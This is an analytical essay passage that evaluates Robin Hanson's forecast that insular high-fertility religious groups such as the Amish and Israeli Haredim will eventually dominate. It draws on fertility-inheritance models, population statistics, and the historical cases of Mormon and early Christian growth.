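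The steady rise is also the model's main weakness. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that the model implies ever-rising fertility in countries that have completed the shift to small families, whereas fertility in developed countries fell over the previous half century. Collins and Page acknowledge their assumption that no new lifestyle or change in circumstances will push fertility down. The heritability of fertility can also change quickly. Among Danish twins it was near zero before the country's fertility fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall, perhaps because a person's own wish for children matters more once contraception and other ways of life are available.

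The cultural version works differently because people can take up a way of life that their parents never had. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, model people who inherit preferences from their parents but also pick up lifestyles from others. A new low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly among everyone whose preferences it suits. People who still have large families then become more common, and fertility recovers. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, fertility may never recover. Collins and Page answer that each new lifestyle would have to appeal to people who had resisted the earlier ones.

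If an insular group's high fertility is partly genetic, people who leave take some of it with them and slow the mainstream's decline. If it comes entirely from the group's norms, they may lose it after leaving.

Arenberg and colleagues don't need to choose between genes and culture. In their model every woman is of a high-fertility or a low-fertility type, and her daughters usually but not always take after her. If nobody moves from low to high, the population shrinks in the long run whenever

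F × p < 1

where F is the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has and p is the chance that a daughter stays high-fertility. This is the same condition as in the formula for fertility and retention in Hanson's case.

They also show that a population can decline when people move in both directions between the high-fertility and low-fertility groups. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women have 0.33. Daughters of high-fertility women follow their mothers 80% of the time, and daughters of low-fertility women do so 75% of the time. Family size is then strongly correlated between generations, and three-quarters of the women are in the high-fertility group, but the population still ends up shrinking by about 1.3% a generation.

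Hanson's insular groups are far from this example. At 85% retention, a group would shrink only if its fertility fell below about 2.4 surviving children per woman. Arenberg and colleagues' other argument, that high-fertility groups may not keep their high fertility, is a more serious challenge to Hanson. They used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, to compare how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. When they divided India into 16 groups by region, religion, education and rural or urban residence, it fell in every group. In the United States, religious women have had more children than nonreligious women, but completed fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

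Unlike the Amish, none of these populations was trying to keep the outside world away, so the surveys provide little evidence about whether insularity can prevent the decline. Arenberg and colleagues accept that groups with high enough fertility and few enough members leaving could still arise.

The link between parents' and children's fertility also changes over time. Vogl, in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, found in data from 40 developing countries that it breaks down when fertility starts to fall and strengthens as the fall continues. This gives some support to the idea of an eventual recovery, since selection has a stronger effect once children resemble their parents again. But Arenberg and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the link remains weak in countries where fertility is already low. Collins and Page are probably right that inheritance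 tends to raise fertility, but their model doesn't show that this effect is stronger than whatever has been lowering fertility.

### Winning with one trait

Even if high fertility spreads, the cultures that have it now might not come to dominate. One of Hanson's readers compared fertility to the gene that lets adults digest milk. Someone in prehistory who knew the gene would spread still couldn't have predicted which people would dominate, because intermarriage could carry it into other groups. Pieces of culture mix even more easily than genes. The future majority might combine Amish-sized families with universities and equality between the sexes. The Amish might also have traits that hold them back in other ways. Hanson replied that the "one" advantage of not heading for extinction was a pretty big deal. That is true, but it doesn't answer the reader's question of whether the advantage could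 be separated from the rest of the culture.

Hanson gives a better answer in *Cultural Rationality*, where he argues that people seldom know which features made a culture succeed, and that humans therefore evolved to copy successful cultures as whole packages. The Amish practices that look easiest to drop, such as the rules against phones and outside schools, may be the ones that protect fertility. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* applies the same reasoning to new communities, whose children would join the dominant culture unless the communities were very insular.

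Readers cite Israel as a counterexample to Hanson's argument because it has high fertility and educated women. Another reader proposed Catholics who accept all of their church's teaching, saying that they have large families, raise their children in contact with the wider culture and work as scientists and software developers. The reader gave no figures for fertility or retention, so this group is only a possible counterexample.

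A hybrid could matter even if it grew more slowly than the Amish. If 100 million people, about one in eighty of those alive today, belonged to a group with four surviving children per woman and 70% retention, the group would double every 56 years. An insular group of three million that doubled every 20 years would need about 158 years to catch up, and by then each group would have some 720 million members. The insular group would then pull ahead, but a world with two such groups would be quite different from one that the Amish had inherited alone.

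Groups that combine liberal values with high fertility might also emerge from within the insular groups. In a reply to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a commenter suggested that a growing Amish population could rediscover liberal values, and liberal groups might split off and become the majority. Such an offshoot would begin with high fertility but would have to keep it without the old rules.

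Hanson partly accepts this objection. In *Cultural Rationality* he writes that assimilation is usually partial, and that merging some of one's own culture into a more adaptive one may be the best way to save it. Insularity makes merging difficult, though, because a group that shuts out television and outside schools will also shut out most of what well-meaning outsiders offer. His argument gives good reason to expect that the winning groups will limit outside influence on whatever affects family size, but much less reason to expect that they will share the theology, clothing or farming of today's Amish.

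### Predicting a winner and endorsing it

Hanson also asks people to change their attitude toward the cultures he expects to win. In *Cultural Rationality*, he says that someone who shares his forecast might respect these cultures as people respect a culture that has conquered their country, and might even open themselves to believing in the Judeo-Christian God. He means this only for people who want to influence the distant future.

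Readers asked whether Hanson would have respected Nazi Germany if it had won World War II. The question is unfair to the communities he has in mind, but it shows that a forecast about numbers can't by itself establish that a group's values are good. A high growth rate shows that a group has many children and keeps them as members. It doesn't show whether those members live well or treat each other justly, or whether the dominant culture does better.

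*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if the Amish replace a culture that can't sustain itself, selection is working as it should, so it is unclear why Hanson calls cultural drift a disaster for humanity. Hanson replied that people value things in their own culture that would be lost, just as Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. He said he used the outside view to show people this threat. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes the same tension as possibly circular, because the wish to protect sacred values from selection is supposed to be part of what is killing the culture.

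Hanson's argument is not circular if his advice is conditional. Someone who values free inquiry and wants it to last has a reason to attach it to a group that will grow, even if they don't believe that growing groups are better or that everything that survives deserves to survive.

Hanson also argues that, all else being equal, cultures with more true beliefs tend to succeed more often, so the expected victory of insular, high-fertility religions is some evidence for their beliefs, though he admits that such evidence is usually weak. It is very weak here, because the Amish believe that Jesus was the Messiah and the Haredim don't, yet both groups are growing fast. Large families and high retention would explain that growth whichever group was right.

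## Whether the Amish and Haredim can keep growing

Hanson's forecast holds only if insular groups keep doubling until they outnumber everyone else. The Amish and the Haredim are growing about as fast as he says, but fertility in both groups has fallen from its peak. Both also depend on a much larger surrounding society, and relying on that society will be harder as their share of the population rises.

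### Current growth

According to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, about 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. The center bases its estimates on almanacs, settlement directories and correspondents' reports in Amish newspapers, and excludes related groups that drive cars. It gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but its figures since 2017 imply 22. The population grew only 2.5% in the latest year, a rate that would double it every 28 years, but one year's change in an estimate like this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

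The longer record is closer to Hanson's claim. *Population Growth*, another page from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, lists 200 church districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, a doubling every 19 years. The number of districts slightly overstates recent population growth, because the average district has shrunk from about 135 people to 128 since 2017.

Estimates of Israel's Haredi population and its growth rate differ. Cahaner and Malach (2025) put the population at 1.45 million, growing 4.2% a year, in the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, written for the Israel Democracy Institute. Regev and Miletzky (2026) put it at 1.31 million, growing 3.45% a year, in the *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*. They use an algorithm to identify Haredim in government records, mainly by school and place of residence, and they argue that the usual estimates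 are too high.

| Group and source | Population | Children per woman | Retention | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish (Young Center; fertility from Stone and colleagues, below) | 421,200 in 2026 | just over 6 | 85% or more | 3.2% | 22 years |
| Israeli Haredim (Cahaner and Malach) | 1.45 million in 2025 | 6.5 in 2021–2023 | not given | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Israeli Haredim (Regev and Miletzky) | 1.31 million in 2025 | 6.2 in 2023 | 86.5% | 3.45% | 20 years |

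Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics put Haredi fertility at 6.64 children per woman in 2020, according to Israel Hayom's *Israeli birthrate on decline data shows* (2022), so the two reports give similar figures for family size.

The growth formula gives nearly the same results as the counts. For the Amish, (6.1 ÷ 2) × 0.85 gives growth of 2.59 times per generation. Amish women have their children at an average age of about 30, and a population that multiplies by 2.59 every 30 years doubles every 22 years. The Haredi figures from Regev and Miletzky give 2.68 times per generation and a doubling time of 21 years. Hanson's figure of two decades is therefore a reasonable approximation. With a doubling time of 22 years instead of 20, the insular groups in the earlier example would take 174 years to equal everyone else in number, instead of 163.

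### Trends in fertility and retention

In *Amish fertility in the United States* (2025), Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff estimated Amish fertility in two independent ways. They identified American Community Survey respondents who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish, and compiled 71 Amish directories covering nearly 55,000 households. Both methods gave just over six children per woman. Fertility among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers rose in the late 2000s and then fell through 2020–2021. Fertility rose over two decades among speakers of Germanic languages who had no phone at home, probably a stricter group.

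The fall is clearer over a longer period. *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement* (Greksa 2021) found that fertility in the Geauga settlement in Ohio fell by about 1.7 births per woman between 1924 and 2014. But retention rose over much of the same period. Steven Nolt, the Young Center's director, cites a case study in which it went from the upper 70s in the 1930s to 90% in 2000, according to The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*. A rise from 78% to 90% makes up for a fall from seven children to about six, which may be why Amish growth has been so steady. Retention can't exceed 100%, though, so a further rise from 90% could make up for a loss of only about 0.6 children per woman.

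Amish affiliations might also grow at very different rates, because they differ in both family size and retention. Troyer (2022) found in *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* that completed family size rises with strictness, from 5.76 births in the relatively liberal New Order to 10.42 among the Swartzentruber Amish. Retention also rises with strictness. Fewer than 6% of children leave the more traditional groups and about half leave the most progressive ones, according to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. The American Spectator puts retention at 86% to 90% for the Old Order and 97% for the Andy Weaver group.

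| Affiliation | Births per woman | Assumed retention | Growth per generation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Order | 5.76 | 50% | 1.44 | 57 years |
| Old Order | 6.09 | 88% | 2.68 | 21 years |
| Andy Weaver | 7.79 | 97% | 3.78 | 16 years |
| Swartzentruber | 10.42 | 94% | 4.90 | 13 years |

These doubling times are rough because the retention rates come from different studies, and probably too short because the calculation ignores deaths in childhood and women who never marry. But the differences between affiliations are so large that the strictest groups should make up a growing share of the Amish, and their growth would partly offset any decline among the rest.

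Internal splits help this process, because when a district relaxes its rules, strict families can leave and keep the old ones. Petrovich recognizes six major Amish affiliations in *More than Forty Affiliations?*, while other scholars count at least 40. The Young Center lists church and leadership conflicts among the reasons families found new settlements. The drawback of splitting is that the Amish have no central body that could run an economy or an army for all of them.

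Regev and Miletzky find that Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to a peak of 7.3 in 2003, as full-time religious study for men became the communal ideal. It then fell to 6.2 by 2020 and has stayed there. The fall was largest among Sephardic Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East. Their fertility is now 5.3, compared with 6.6 in the Litvak stream and 7.0 among Hasidim.

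A steeper decline may be coming. The Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) forecasts that Haredi fertility will drop to 4.3 children per woman. Ynet's *For first time since Israel's founding, population growth falls below 1%* indicates that the drop would start from 6.48 and take about a decade. At 4.3 children per woman and current retention, the Haredim would double every 34 years. If every insular group slowed that much, they would need about 230 years to equal everyone else in number in the earlier example.

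The Taub Center bases its forecast on women now in their twenties, so the forecast could be too low if these women are having children later rather than having fewer. Regev and Miletzky report that the share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married fell from 46% in 2014 to about 35% in 2024, which suggests some delay. But Cahaner and Malach see no substantial change over the decade in women's age at first birth. Israel's Jewish births rose by 2.6% in the first half of 2026, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Jewish Births Surge in 2026, Defying Fertility Slump Across Wealthy World* (2026), but that total doesn't separate Haredi mothers from others.

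### Whether a large group can stay insular

In *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, Kevin Drum argues that growth will eventually end itself, because groups that stay insular stay small and groups that open up have fewer children: "Big and insular just isn't a stable combination." He points to earlier panics about Catholics, Hispanics and evangelicals taking over the United States. He also thinks that keeping women at home and poorly educated is the simple, unattractive secret of high fertility.

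Haredi women don't fit Drum's rule well. Cahaner and Malach report that 81% of them have jobs, almost as many as among other Jewish women in Israel, and that 77% of Haredi girls take at least one school-leaving exam, up from 31% in 2008–2009. Yet Haredi women still have more than six children each on average. Drum may be right about the direction of the effect, since Regev and Miletzky suspect that women's entry into demanding jobs is one reason fertility has fallen, but the effect has been much weaker than his rule implies. The Haredim are also already a sizable group, at one in seven or eight Israelis.

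The Amish haven't faced that test yet. They make up about 0.1% of the US population and have traditionally lived by farming. As farmland has become expensive, more Amish men have gone into carpentry, construction and other trades. Troyer found that Old Order farming families in Holmes County averaged 6.88 children and non-farming families 5.90. If 85% of children stay Amish, the population would double every 19 years at the farming families' birth rate and every 23 years at the non-farming families' rate.

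Leaving farming may not cause even that gap. Troyer thinks farmers want more children because farms need many workers. But he also found that ministers had 6.54 children on average and laymen 5.89, which he attributes to ministers' deeper religious commitment. Perhaps the most committed families also try hardest to keep farming. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the share of men who farm has declined steadily without a fall in fertility, according to Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish*.

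One reader told Hanson that 300 million Amish couldn't all live in small rural communities, and that moving to cities would expose them to mainstream culture. An unsigned reply on Overcoming Bias, apparently Hanson's, says the danger comes from mixing with outsiders, not from cities themselves. As the Amish become a larger share of the population, they could build their own towns, and later bigger ones.

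Israel offers some evidence on whether living apart keeps fertility high, because some Haredim there live in their own cities and others live in mixed ones. Regev and Miletzky put Haredi fertility at 7.1 children per woman in Modi'in Illit, an almost entirely Haredi city, and at 3.4 in Tel Aviv. Part of the difference must come from which Haredim choose to live in each city. Living apart also doesn't guarantee that fertility stays high. In Elad, another city built for Haredim, it fell from 8.5 in 2002 to 5.2 in 2023, which Regev and Miletzky link to the city's Sephardic communities.

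The Haredim have become less insular. Cahaner and Malach report that 69% now use the internet, up from 28% in 2008. Fertility has so far held up better than one might expect, but the first children to grow up with widespread internet access are only now starting families.

### Dependence on everyone else

The Amish refuse many technologies but buy and sell in the American economy and use modern medicine. Penn State gives their life expectancy as 81.2 years. If Hanson is right that a shrinking world will lose much of its productive capacity, the Amish could lose some of that trade and medical care. If one Amish child in four died before adulthood, as happened in many societies before modern medicine, the Amish population would still grow, but it would double every 31 years instead of the current 22, which is slower than Hanson assumes.

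The Haredim depend on the state much more directly. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, a share that has barely changed in ten years, compared with 87% of other Jewish men. The number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, to about 169,000, and Cahaner and Malach think increased state support is probably why. A third of Haredi families are poor. Haredi households pay a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households.

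Israel now has about six other residents for every Haredi. Regev and Miletzky expect the Haredi share of the population to reach 23% by 2065 if current rates continue, which would leave just over three other residents per Haredi. The official projection, which they criticize, is 32% and would leave about two. Supporting the Haredim on today's terms would then become very expensive, so either the terms or the Haredim would have to change.

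Regev and Miletzky say that reductions in child allowances may have contributed to the fall in Haredi fertility after 2003. But even if fertility fell to an average of five children, there would be 3.8 million Haredim in 2065, a doubling about every 26 years. Losing subsidies would slow the growth without ending it, unless the need to earn a living also led many more people to leave the community.

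Military service already causes conflict. Tercatin reports in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* that Haredim are 23.5% of those eligible for the military and will be 40% by 2050. Only 2,560 Haredi men enlisted in 2024, and Cahaner and Malach say most recruits the army classes as Haredi no longer call themselves that. The push to draft Haredim can also keep them out of official jobs. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* describes draft efforts aimed at men who have left religious study and hold such jobs, which gives others a reason to stay in study or work off the books.

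According to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*, the Amish are also exempt from any military draft, from the requirement to attend school until age sixteen, and from Social Security. These exemptions place almost no burden on other Americans while the Amish are so few. If the Amish were a quarter of the population, the exemptions would be as contentious as the Haredi exemptions are in Israel.

The reply about Amish towns also addresses defense. It suggests that the Amish object less to war than to having impressionable young men train alongside outsiders, and that a larger Amish population could form its own units. This explanation is doubtful for the Amish, because Anabaptists treated nonviolence as a religious duty long before there were Amish communities in America to protect. It fits the Haredim better, since many of them fear that army service will draw their sons away from the community.

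A hostile majority could slow these groups' growth without persecuting anyone, by ending the school exemption or the yeshiva stipends. Some of Hanson's readers imagine aging, technologically advanced societies seizing the children of fertile ones for "forced re-education", but ending these benefits would be simpler and could pass as ordinary policy. Hanson's advice to leave such groups alone is meant to prevent this kind of interference.

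Growth also brings votes. The two main Haredi parties raised their combined share of the vote from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022, and Israeli governments have often needed their support. An insular group may therefore be most at risk when it is big enough for others to resent the cost but too small to protect itself politically. At their present pace, the Amish would take nearly 70 years just to reach 1% of the current US population.

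### Mormons and early Christians

The reviewer who found Eric Kaufmann's forecast failing for most religious groups also named the Amish, a few related Anabaptist groups and the Haredim as the clearest exceptions to falling religious fertility. The evidence for Hanson's forecast therefore comes from a very small part of humanity, though he needs only a few exceptions. The reviewer expected Amish fertility or retention to fall somewhat before the Amish reached 1% of the US population, because they were running short of affordable land.

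The Mormons show how a long record of fast growth can end. Kaufmann wrote that they had grown by an average of more than 40% per decade since 1830, enough to double about every 20 years. He also cited the sociologist Rodney Stark's projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, which assumed a more cautious 30% per decade. By the church's own count, membership grew only 18% between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 million to 16.7 million. The number of children added to its rolls each year fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic.

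Hanson had already doubted that the Mormons could keep growing for long, because they are so well connected to the rest of society. They attend universities, run large companies and stand for president. Their slowdown supports his view that insularity matters. It also means that the Amish record he cites, of doubling every two decades for more than a century, does not prove that they will keep doing so.

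Hanson has compared the future rise of insular groups to the way Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire. Rodney Stark's estimates in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) at first seem to support the comparison strongly. Stark starts with 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and assumes their number grew by 40% a decade, doubling about every 21 years. At that rate, there would have been nearly 34 million Christians by 350, more than half the empire's population.

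But births can't explain growth that fast in the ancient world. So many Roman children died that women needed about five or six births each to keep the population constant. Growth of 40% a decade multiplies a population by about 2.5 per generation, so Christians would have needed roughly 12 to 15 births per woman. Stark thinks Christians did have more surviving children than pagans, but he attributes much of the growth to conversion through friends and relatives, which required Christians to keep close ties with people outside the church. A commenter on Drum's post said "proselytizing" would describe them better than "insular".

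The Amish gain almost no converts. Anderson and Thiehoff found only 154 in nearly a century, according to Amish America's *Study*, and many of those later left. Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave, while only 1.5% of other young Jews become Haredi.

The Roman case therefore shows that a small religious minority can double every two decades until it dominates an empire, but it isn't a precedent for doing so through births alone. Modern medicine has made it possible to grow that fast through births, and a group that does so can't run out of potential converts because it doesn't need them. But it has to retain nearly all of its children as members, including those who grow up after the group has become too large for its neighbors to ignore.
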